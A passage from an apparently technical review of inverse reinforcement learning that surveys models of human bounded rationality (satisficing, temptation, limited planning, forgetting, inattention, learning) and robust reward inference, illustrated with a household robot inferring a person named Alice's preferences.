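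The method also needs a lot of data. Its best results came from 1,280 tasks with up to 10,000 labelled states each. Cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the average score on the carrying task from 78% to 2% when the demonstrations circled the wrong point. When the labels left parts of the space uncovered, the network sometimes predicted high rewards where there were none, and the newly trained arm went there.

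In the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues used, a version of the method scored close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people. This suggests that the behaviour contained enough information and that Shah and colleagues' learned planner had failed to extract it.

The labels came from the simulator, where the experimenters had written the reward functions. Nobody has such a record for Alice or anyone else. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the labels from ratings, preferences or facial expressions, but leave this for future work. Whoever chose the source would also be choosing the normative assumptions. For example, a network trained on labels taken from what people say they want would learn to predict what they say.

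### How economists separate wants from beliefs

Economists have faced a similar problem since the 1980s in *dynamic discrete choice*, where they infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this field alongside inverse reinforcement learning and finds that the two often use the same equations. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise some reward, and even then they have to ask whether the data could identify it.

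The bias usually can't be learned from behaviour, because there are more unknowns than behaviour can determine. In a world with ten states and two actions, unlimited observation gives ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. The unknowns are twenty rewards, a discount factor, and 180 numbers describing the person's beliefs about where each action leads.

Economists reduce the unknowns by making assumptions:

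- *Rational expectations* means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which researchers can estimate from what actually happens. This rules out Alice's false belief that her dishwasher is broken.
- Researchers often take the discount factor γ as given. Under rational expectations, certain restrictions on the rewards can make it possible to estimate γ instead.
- To fix the rewards, researchers either use a formula with few parameters or assume that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state.

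With beliefs, γ and an anchor action fixed, ten unknown rewards remain in the example, and the ten observed probabilities determine them. But a wrong anchor can give wrong rewards even though the model fits perfectly. Suppose an economist studying Alice's tap assumes that doing nothing has a reward of zero whether or not the tap drips, which implies that the drip doesn't bother her. If she did repair it, the economist would have to conclude that she enjoys plumbing, and might then predict that she would turn down a free repair.

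Without such restrictions, researchers can fit any behaviour by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. If Alice leaves the tap alone on 90% of days, leaving it gets a reward of about −0.1 and repairing it about −2.3. If researchers set rewards this way in every situation, their predictions are perfect whatever γ is. But this treats Alice as the perfectly rational agent from the table, who wants whatever she does, so researchers learn nothing from the rewards beyond what she does.

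Some anchors are easier to defend, such as the assumption Peter Lee and colleagues made in a study of serialised fiction that a reader who stops reading gets nothing further from the story. Different kinds of data can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two environments can identify their rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Another result shows that observing experts who plan over different horizons can identify their rewards and discount factors.

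If researchers already know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Axel Anderson and colleagues estimated the players' beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. They argue that distorted beliefs led the players to serve suboptimally. This resembles the first setting in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers used known rewards to infer how a person plans.

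A robot may not need to identify the whole reward function. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. But these results generally assume that people maximise a reward. They found relatively little work on people with limited rationality, or on whether people choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they have false beliefs.

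### Missing information that looks like bias

Economists, unlike most IRL researchers, explain the randomness in the Boltzmann formula by assuming that the person always takes the best action but responds to circumstances the researcher can't see. An apparent mistake may therefore be a sensible response to those circumstances. The standard models assume that the circumstances change independently from one moment to the next, so they don't cover hidden information that stays relevant for weeks.

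Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from medicine. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, even though they are always right.

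One method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to make sense. It first fits a single reward function to all the recorded cases. Then, with that function fixed, it looks for the smallest adjustment to each case that would make the person's actions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the person may have known something important that is missing from the records.

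In a simulated navigation task, the expert used a hidden signal to decide whether to turn left or right. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted 68% of the moves around the junction, and the adjustments raised this to almost 100%. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent ones. When one signal controlled two turns, the adjustment was only 1.1, so its size reflected the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions.

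The researchers also used records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care. The average adjustment was 13.7 when the method used only the time of each decision, and 5.6 when it also used the recorded clinical measurements. The drop fits the idea that the adjustments measure missing information, and the remaining 5.6 suggests that the doctors may have used information that nobody recorded. The adjustments raised the accuracy of predictions from 63% to 89%, but this is weaker evidence because the method fitted them to the same decisions it was predicting.

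Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were close to optimal. If a doctor chose treatments carelessly, the method would still produce adjustments that would look like missing information. The method can therefore show how much the records might be leaving out, but not whether they leave anything out.

The same doubt applies to Alice's tap. Her landlord may have emailed to say that builders will replace the whole bathroom next month, in which case leaving the tap alone is sensible and there is no bias to learn. The method from the hospital study relies on similar recorded situations in which people acted differently. A robot that finds one tap on one day has nothing to compare it with, so it can't tell Alice from a procrastinator unless it can read her email.

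## Modelling people's limits explicitly

A robot can't work out Alice's limits from her behaviour alone, but its designers can build some of them into the human model. In such a model, Alice may forget things or look only two steps ahead, but she doesn't aim for what she hates. Researchers have written them for limited planning, temptation, faulty memory and several other limits.

### Stopping early and planning a few steps

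In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked people to choose among money prizes, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. Working out each amount took effort, and people regularly missed the largest. Most of them went through the options one at a time and stopped at the first that was good enough.

The level that counted as good enough depended on the task. In sets of ten prizes, the estimated level was a third lower when each prize took seven operations to work out than when it took three, as we would expect if people settle for less when searching is harder. It was also over 60% higher in sets of forty prizes than in sets of ten, which the theory doesn't predict.

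People who stop early when arranging a kitchen may leave things in places that are good enough but not the best. Suppose Alice tried to put her baking trays in the drawer under the oven, found that they didn't fit, and put them on top of the fridge. Their location shows that the top of the fridge was good enough and the drawer wasn't, but it isn't evidence about the cupboard by the window, which she never tried. A robot that assumed near-optimal behaviour would infer that she likes the top of the fridge best.

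The order in which people look therefore affects where things end up. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

A finished arrangement doesn't show the order in which a person considered the options. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, explains that choices alone can't test whether people stop at a good-enough option. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, this is because, if the search order can change each time, we can explain any choice by assuming that every option was good enough and the person happened to see the chosen one first. A record of what people looked at makes the theory testable, because the theory predicts that they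 will choose the last option they saw unless they looked at all of them.

People also plan only a limited number of steps ahead. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people plan further ahead in a game as they become more expert. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a very short-sighted rule, under which people act as if their next round of searching were their last. Someone following this rule stops when one more round doesn't seem worthwhile, even if three more would be.

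People who plan only a short way ahead can leave a mess that nobody wanted at any stage. Say Alice built a bookcase in the corridor, where there was room to work, and then found that it wouldn't go through the study door. It is still in the corridor, and everybody walks around it.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers preferences, beliefs and impatience together. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but changes how the person values an action *a* in state *s*:

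EU(*s*, *a*, *d*) = U(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *k* · *d*) + average of EU(*s′*, *a′*, *d* + 1)

U is the reward, *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of hyperbolic discounting. When the person acts, *d* is 0. A naive person predicts the next action *a′* as if the delay would still count then, whereas a sophisticated person predicts it with *d* set back to 0. If the person is unsure about the world, the average also covers the states they consider possible, and these may not include the true state.

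Given a path that somebody took, the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of these properties:

P(U, beliefs, *k*, β, type | path) ∝ P(path | U, beliefs, *k*, β, type) × P(U, beliefs, *k*, β, type)

Here "type" means whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Evans and colleagues divided each quantity into a grid of values and calculated the probability of every combination.

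In their main example, someone walking to lunch skips the nearest doughnut shop, heads for a vegetarian café, and turns into a second doughnut shop on the way. A consistent person who wanted a doughnut would have stopped at the first shop, which was closer, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking.

We can see how temptation explains the walk by adding some numbers. Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 points at once and costs her 8 a step later, while the café gives her nothing at once and 14 points a step later. With *k* = 1, her options look like this:

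| | Nearest doughnut shop | Second doughnut shop | Café, past the second shop | Café, by a detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Value at the start | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Value at the second shop's door | | 6.0 | 3.5 | |

A naive person sets off for the café by the short route, then gives in and buys a doughnut at the second shop. A sophisticated person knows that she would do the same on that route, and at the start the doughnut is worth only 0.9 to her, so she takes the detour.

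If the robot knew everything except how good the café is, it could infer from the naive person's walk that the café's later benefit is between about 9 and 24 points. If the benefit were smaller, she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were larger, she would have resisted the doughnut. Throughout this range, the café is worth more to her than the doughnut, which gives her 2 points in total. Evans and colleagues' model similarly inferred that the walker was either very erratic or naive, and that a naive walker must prefer the café, though not by too much.

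The detour is more ambiguous, because she may have been avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The model keeps both explanations. The detour suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the shop was open, but it isn't evidence of how much she likes them if she didn't believe that.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously favoured the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who didn't know this, wrote their own explanations. Like the model, they favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

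In the last test, 50 participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, on the detour. The model put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the participants thought the person did. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. But the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split. These tests also show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and people can be wrong about one another. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard.

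The model needs data on the route. A robot that found only a doughnut bag on Alice's table would learn much less, because it would have no evidence of the nearest shop or the walk past it.

### Running out of thinking time

Under the Boltzmann formula, Alice is as likely to find a good plan when it is hard to work out as when it is obvious. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead give each person a limited budget of computation, B, and infer it together with the rewards:

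P(*a* | *s*) = Σ over B of p(B) × π(*a* | *s*, R, B)

Here π describes what a person with reward function R would do after running a planning method for B steps. Trying every value of B up to twenty often takes only one run, because many planning methods improve one answer step by step, so a twenty-step run also gives the answers for all the smaller values.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated five people walking through mazes with planning budgets between 1 and 20. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. They attribute the method's remaining errors to the rewards, so it seems to have learned how far people planned better than what they wanted.

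They then fitted the method to real chess games. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and when players had more time to think, so they do seem to measure planning. The method improved prediction only slightly, from 43.8% to 44.2% of moves when they grouped players by strength, and it made almost no difference in a game about describing colours. Chess also avoids the main difficulty with Alice, because the researchers could assume that everybody wanted to win.

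Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each time the person needs a plan, the model draws a search budget at random from a negative binomial distribution, as if the person might give up after considering each new state. The search favours states that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal, with probability proportional to

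exp(−(cost so far + estimated distance to the goal) / noise)

When the budget runs out, the person follows the partial plan, and searches again at its end or when something unexpected happens.

To infer the goal, the algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new action, it extends the guesses and gives more weight to those that predicted that action. In one test, a person uses their only key on a door that leads towards a blue gem, without noticing that a second door needs another key. The person never gets the gem, but the algorithm still infers that they wanted it.

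Here is how often the algorithm's top guess was right after three quarters of each path. The last column gives the Boltzmann model an unfair advantage, because the experimenters told it in advance which states the paths would visit:

| Task | Interrupted planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
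| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks because its calculation never converged. This failure shows how much computation it takes to plan every goal to the end, and is weak evidence that the model's assumptions about people are wrong. On the gem task, the Boltzmann model took 154 seconds per step, while interrupted planning took less than one.

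The researchers had also generated the imperfect paths with the same kind of planner that the algorithm assumes. A fairer test used paths from five volunteers, and the algorithm's top guess was right for 79% of the paths on the gems and 73% on the blocks. In a pilot where eight people judged ten paths, the algorithm's inferences correlated more closely with theirs (0.89) than the Boltzmann model's did (0.51).

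*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) adopts a newer version that is closer to the Boltzmann formula. The person still chooses actions by the formula, but uses rough estimates of Q that a short search improves at each step.

A robot that used such a model could explain the bookcase by inferring that Alice began a sensible plan, didn't think as far ahead as the door frame, and got stuck.

### Lasting quirks and uneven care

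People who always take the long way to work need a model in which today's choice resembles yesterday's. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula once, to a person's whole way of behaving, instead of applying it at each step:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward for a person who follows policy π. Each action is evidence about the person's policy, so it helps to predict their next action. There are too many policies to list, so the researchers train a neural network that takes a state and a few random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each set of random numbers represents one person's habits. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another.

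They tested it on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make soup together. Using less than three minutes of a player's gameplay, the model predicted that player's behaviour far better than the Boltzmann formula did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. The goal of the game was known, so the test didn't involve inferring what the player wanted.

The inference from Alice's pans depends heavily on how the designers set β. Suppose she can adopt one of two lasting rules, "pans high" or "pans low", and one suits her better by 1 point a day. If J counts a single day's benefit and β is 1, finding the pans in the high cupboard favours the hypothesis that she prefers them there by 2.7 to 1, however long they stay there. If J adds up the benefit over thirty days and β is still 1, the odds return to ten trillion to one. The model allows for habits, but it treats a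 habit that loses her many points in total as very unlikely.

Alice may also be careful in some places and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary with the state:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ over states in the path of β(*s*) × R(*s*))

As with a single β, only the product of β(*s*) and the reward R(*s*) affects behaviour. An Alice who values the garage highly but is careless there looks the same as one who values it little but is careful there. Lerner therefore needs data from several people who want the same thing and are careless in different places. That requirement is reasonable for players of one game, but not for someone who lives alone. The evidence is also slight, because Lerner didn't run most of the planned experiments and reports only that the method recovered the right values in one small simulated grid.

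### Forgetting and not noticing

The three jars of mustard in Alice's fridge might be due to poor memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on a corrupted memory. At each step:

1. Each thing the person has seen has some chance of dropping out of memory.
2. The person works out what is probably true from the memories that remain, using Bayes' rule.
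3. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, P(*a*) ∝ exp(β · Q(belief, *a*)), where the belief comes from step 2.

The test used a T-shaped maze. A simulated person could look at an object in a side room, then had to walk to whichever end of the corridor held the same object. With perfect memory, the person looked once and went straight there. When the chance of forgetting at each step was 40%, the person looked for longer, and when it was 70%, the person went back to check. A person who forgot everything guessed without looking.

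An exact calculation of the forgetting rate would have to consider every history the person might remember. By the researchers' formula, this would take about 35 trillion operations for just five possible states and ten steps. They used random samples instead and recovered the rate accurately within 100 steps. When the true rate was 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while partway through, which shows how similar different limits can look.

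They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It didn't intervene when people had good memories, mostly reminded the moderately forgetful, and told the most forgetful which way to go. This is useful for a household robot, which has to decide whether to remind someone about the mustard or take over the shopping. But all the users were simulated, and the method was given their goal and everything about how their memory worked except the rate of forgetting.

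Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who haven't noticed the difference between two things. The paper, from July 2026, is about people comparing the answers of AI systems, but its formula could apply to any choice between A and B:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = *h* + *m* × (R(A) − R(B))

Here *m* is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and *h* is a tendency to pick one option by default. An even split can mean that the options are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

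If *m* is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards, like a wrong β. If it varies, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose Alice is choosing between kettles worth 2, 1 and 0 points to her. B and C are the same model, but C has a dent, so she sees that difference at once. A is a different design, and its advantages take some effort to notice. With Xing's example values, she chooses like this:

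| Pair | True difference | Attention *m* | How often she picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

She picks the better kettle most of the time in every pair. But a robot that assumes she pays equal attention to every pair can still rank them wrongly. If it sees each pair equally often and fits one score to each kettle, it gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. It concludes that B is the best, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident. B's large win over the dented kettle raises its score above A's, and A's narrow win over B is too small to offset this.

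When *m* is zero, the choice doesn't depend on the rewards. The dust on the vase on Alice's high shelf would then reflect only what happens by default, and no amount of it would be evidence about what she wants. When attention is low but not zero, each choice gives only a little evidence. For example, if a robot has to identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, and the true difference between them is 1 point, then by Xing's formula it needs at least 4 choices if *m* is 1 and at least 325 if *m* is 0.1.

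The robot can't find *m* by watching choices either. Xing proves that with suitable defaults, any set of rewards fits the same data. The calculation about the dusty vase assumed a 60% chance that Alice had never attended to it, and that figure would have to come from other evidence, such as a record of where she looks.

Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes on a website where people compare AI systems. If every system had a single score, preferences would never run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The circular part of the votes was 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that a single score doesn't fit the votes, but weaker evidence of uneven attention, because combining votes from many people asking different questions can also produce circles.

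### People who are still finding out

Alice's new coffee machine has been in three places in two weeks. Each move shows how she reacted to the previous place, but most models would treat the moves as noise.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a learner by two rules, one that turns current estimates into behaviour and one that updates the estimates after each attempt. For every candidate reward function, the observer simulates the learner from the beginning:

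1. Work out how the simulated learner would behave now.
2. Raise or lower the candidate's probability according to how well this matches what the person did.
3. Fill in the rewards that the person would have received if the candidate were right.
4. Update the simulated learner with those rewards, and go on to the next attempt.

In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. If each button gives each fruit half the time, an experienced person has no reason to prefer either button, so their presses reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner doesn't know the odds, so one who likes apples tends to press the same button again after getting an apple and to switch after a banana, and this pattern reveals the preference.

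Learners were also more informative in a larger grid when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative when people chose more precisely (β = 10). However, the observer had to model the person as a learner. There were 25 candidate reward functions, and the true one started with a probability of 4%. If the observer assumed that a learner was an experienced person, this probability had barely risen after 181 attempts. The observer did much better if it assumed that the person was learning and was only moderately wrong about how.

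This method requires every attempt in order, along with what the person believed at the start. A kitchen normally shows only the last place the person tried. But if there are rings of dried coffee on the shelf and the windowsill, the robot can tell that Alice tried both and moved on.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, an October 2026 paper, try to recover what a learner currently believes about the options. They assume that the probability of choosing option *a* is

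q(*a*) = v( (μ(*a*) − κ) / σ(*a*) )

where μ is the person's estimate of how good the option is, σ is the person's uncertainty about it, and v is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate σ from how often the person has tried each option, then run the curve backwards to get μ. The constant cancels when we compare two options.

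Suppose Alice puts the machine on the worktop 84% of the time and on the shelf 16% of the time, and is equally uncertain about both (σ = 0.5). If v is the normal curve, these probabilities correspond to +1 and −1, so she believes the worktop is better by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 point.

The calculation becomes unreliable once Alice settles on one choice. If she makes that choice 99.9% of the time, the estimated difference is 3.1 points, and at 99.99% it is 3.7, so an error too small to notice would change the answer by more than half a point. The observer also needs good estimates of the probabilities. To get them in one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had the learner make 500 to 2,000 choices at a time without updating its beliefs. Alice will never move her coffee machine that often. If she gave up on the shelf after one unlucky spill, the method would recover her low opinion of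 it, which might be mistaken.

### Putting such a person into the room

The tests of these models used paths, moves or comparisons, and none used a single room. But RLSP, which adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to a room, uses the human model in only one place, the policy π. Designers could replace that policy with one that also depends on Alice's state of mind *z* (what she remembers, has noticed or is planning) and on her limits ψ, such as her forgetting rate:

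p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over ψ of p(ψ) × Σ over pasts and states of mind of [ p(start) × Π π(*a* | *s*, *z*, θ, ψ) × Π P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × Π P(*z′* | *z*, *s′*, ψ) ]

Here p(start) also covers her state of mind at the beginning.

The amount of computation the robot needs depends on which limit it models. Present bias adds little, because a naive Alice plans as though she will be consistent from tomorrow. The robot needs only one ordinary plan and a small correction for today. Hyperbolic discounting takes more computation because her plan changes every day. Over 30 steps, the robot would need 465 rounds of calculation instead of 30.

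Attention and memory are harder to model, because RLSP keeps a running total for every state. Tracking whether Alice had noticed each of ten objects would split every state into 1,024, so a kitchen with 10,000 states would need about ten million totals.

Sampling would avoid the full list, but the sampling methods for interrupted planning and faulty memory rely on correcting the guesses after every action, and a robot that sees only the final room can correct them only once. If one simulated past in 100,000 ends in the observed room, the robot needs about 100,000 simulations to get each useful one, and more for other values of θ. Simulating backwards from the observed room, as Deep RLSP does, would help, but the robot would have to guess what Alice had in mind when it arrived. RLSP also adjusts θ in small steps, which works badly with a planner that stops partway, because a slight change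 in θ may have no effect or may abruptly redirect the search.

The bookcase example shows what the robot would gain from modelling Alice's limits, and how much it would depend on assumptions. Suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to want the bookcase in the corridor or in the study. If she wants it in the corridor, it will be there with probability 0.9. If she wants it in the study, it will be in the corridor with probability 0.02 if she plans well and 0.5 if she plans only a few steps ahead. The study door frame also has scrape marks, which have probability 0.6 if she wanted the bookcase in the study and 0.05 if she didn't.

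| Chance that she plans only a few steps | Odds from the bookcase alone | Odds with the scrape marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 to 1 for the corridor | 3.8 to 1 for the corridor |
| 10% | 13 to 1 for the corridor | 1.1 to 1 for the corridor |
| 50% | 3.5 to 1 for the corridor | 3.5 to 1 for the study |

A robot that assumes she always plans well still concludes that she wants the bookcase in the corridor, even after seeing the marks. A robot that starts with a 50% chance that she plans only a short way ahead gets the right answer. But the robot can't work out which row to use from one bookcase.

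## Inference that tolerates a wrong human model

A robot can't tell from one bookcase in a corridor how far ahead Alice plans, but it may be able to limit the harm from guessing wrong. Several techniques try to do this without knowing which bias she has. Each still needs some assumption about how her behaviour relates to her wishes, but that assumption can be weaker than supposing she acts near-optimally.

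### Losing confidence when nothing fits

Most applications of the Boltzmann formula fix β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate β together with the reward, and used β as a measure of how well the robot understood the person. The robot holds a belief about every combination of weights θ and rationality β, and updates it after each demonstration *x*:

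new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(*x* | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β)

If some reward function on the robot's list explains the demonstration well, the belief concentrates on that function and a high β. If none does, the person looks erratic under every hypothesis, and the belief shifts towards β = 0. At that value every θ predicts the demonstration equally well, so the robot keeps the opinion it started with. (Doubling θ and halving β changes nothing, so the researchers fixed the length of θ to make values of β comparable.)

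Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of possible preferences covered efficient movement, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to infer the right preference with confidence. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that wasn't on the list, the robot spread its belief over all the reward functions at the lowest values of β.

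In another study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it as it worked. Here the robot estimated β from how efficient each push was:

β ≈ *k* / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knew about, *k* is the number of directions in which the person could push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants to lower the cup pushes straight down, so u and u\* nearly match and β is high. Someone tilting the cup upright also lowers it a little, but very inefficiently, so β is low. Estimating β significantly reduced the errors in the robot's later behaviour when people corrected a feature it didn't know about, but made no significant difference when they corrected one it did.

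The method failed when a wrong explanation happened to fit. When the person was in a different place at the start, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their body also kept it away from the laptop. In those cases, the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop.

Alice's habits would mislead the robot in the same way. Suppose it watches her pans for thirty days, allows β to be 0, 1 or 10, and considers it equally likely that she values the high cupboard 1 point more or 1 point less than the low one. The pans stay in the high cupboard throughout, so the robot ends up more than 99.9% sure that β is 10 and that she prefers the high cupboard. If it watched a dishcloth that spent fifteen days on the oven door and fifteen on the tap, it would assign 97% probability to β = 0 and stay undecided about which place she prefers. Estimating β therefore protects the robot from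 being misled by inconsistent behaviour, but not by habit or steady neglect, because these are very consistent.

A newer method gives each feature its own β. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter to this person, or the cup may have taken all their attention. The model is

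P(*x*) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · fᵢ(*x*) )

where fᵢ is the total of feature *i*. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits equally well. The robot therefore looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compares this with simulated people who do or don't care about the feature. It takes low variation as a sign of attention, and asks the person about features that vary a lot.

This would catch the laptop, but it would probably miss the pans. Their position doesn't vary, so the robot would count it as something Alice attends to. Better simulations could help with dust. If they showed dust settling on everything nobody wipes, the robot could infer that a vase can be equally dusty every week without anybody wanting it that way. For the pans, the simulated people who don't care would have to leave things where they are, so the designers would need to model habit after all.

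### Allowing for a limited loss

The robot could also stop asking which reward function is most probable, and keep every one under which Alice's behaviour lost her no more than a certain amount. Researchers call the result a *feasible reward set*. Take the tap that she left dripping for 30 days, when repairing it would have been 10 points of trouble. If a day without the drip is worth *v* points to her, a repair on day 1 would have gained her 30*v* − 10. If the robot allows for a loss of up to L points, then

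30*v* − 10 ≤ L, so *v* ≤ (10 + L) / 30

| Loss allowed (L) | Highest possible value of a day without the drip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 1 |

The true value is 1, so the robot must allow for a loss of at least 20 to avoid ruling it out. The robot doesn't need to know why Alice lost those points. She could have procrastinated, forgotten, or wrongly believed that the landlord was sending a plumber.

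An unrepaired tap sets only an upper limit on *v*, since an Alice who doesn't mind the drip loses nothing by leaving it. A late repair is more informative. If she mended the tap on day 10, no value of *v* fits unless the robot allows for a loss of at least 3 points, because someone who minded enough to do the job should have done it on day 1. A robot that allowed for a smaller loss would at least discover that she isn't optimal. If the allowed loss is 5 points, *v* must be between 0.24 and 0.56, and if it is 9 points, *v* must be between 0.05 and 1.

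Other people's behaviour can narrow the set too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that observes one optimal person and several others, and knows the most that each of the others could be losing. Suppose Alice's neighbour is optimal, has the same tap and minds the drip exactly as much as she does. The neighbour's repair on day 1 shows that *v* is at least 1/3. If Alice lost at most 20 points by leaving her tap unrepaired, *v* is at most 1.

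Poiani and colleagues prove that a suboptimal person adds information only when they do something the optimal person doesn't, and that the set of possible reward functions shrinks most when the allowed loss is small. The robot also needs more data because it has to estimate everyone's behaviour, and the amount can rise sharply if the suboptimal people rarely take some actions.

In a real building, it may be that nobody behaves optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require anyone to. The robot has a limit on each person's loss, which is how far their behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps only the reward functions that respect all the limits. Each new person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct and either of two conditions holds, the behaviour that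 is best under the true reward function loses little under any reward function left in the set.

- Some mixture of the observed people behaves almost like an optimal person. The loss is then at most ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε, where d and d\* describe how often the mixture and the optimal person take each action in each situation, and ε is the mixture's average allowed loss.
- For every badly wrong reward function, somebody's behaviour rules it out. This can happen even if everyone is far from optimal, but the limits must be tight. A limit well above someone's real loss rules out little.

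The researchers tested the second possibility in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each simulated person knew what to do at only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much the truly best behaviour would lose under it. The average loss fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all twenty. With a standard method based on the Boltzmann formula, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the pooled behaviour and nineteen of the twenty people were wrong at any given portal.

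This result is promising for neglect, since the people in a building may each look after different things. But the simulated people all wanted the same thing, whereas Alice's neighbours may not mind a drip.

The limits are also hard to set. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but nobody can check an inferred reward against Alice's true one. A limit that is right today may be wrong next month. If her tap drips for 60 days and the robot still allows for a loss of only 20, it concludes that *v* is at most 1/2 and rules out the true value.

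Even with correct limits, the robot has to choose a reward function from the set. The set always includes one that gives every state the same score, because nobody can lose anything under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such useless answers by picking the reward function that makes the observed people look best compared with a much worse policy, such as acting at random. This method would work badly for Alice's tap. Someone acting at random would occasionally repair the tap, so Alice looks best by comparison if repairs are worth as little as possible. The robot would therefore pick the lowest *v* it considers and leave the tap dripping.

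Abdel Sadek and colleagues limit the loss differently. They assume only that the average loss per step of a person who is still learning shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, a robot can guess that the person's last choice is best, and its total loss will exceed the person's by at most one step's worth of reward. But under this assumption no method can reliably learn how much better the best option is. Alice's coffee machine probably fits the assumption, since she will eventually settle on a good place for it, but her pans don't, because she has lost the same amount every day for six years.

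### Learning from better and worse examples

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the person look nearly optimal, so a robot that follows it will tend to repeat the person's mistakes. In 2019 Brown, Goo and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns from a ranking instead. It takes several attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best, and looks for a reward function that gives the better attempts higher totals:

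P(B ranks above A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

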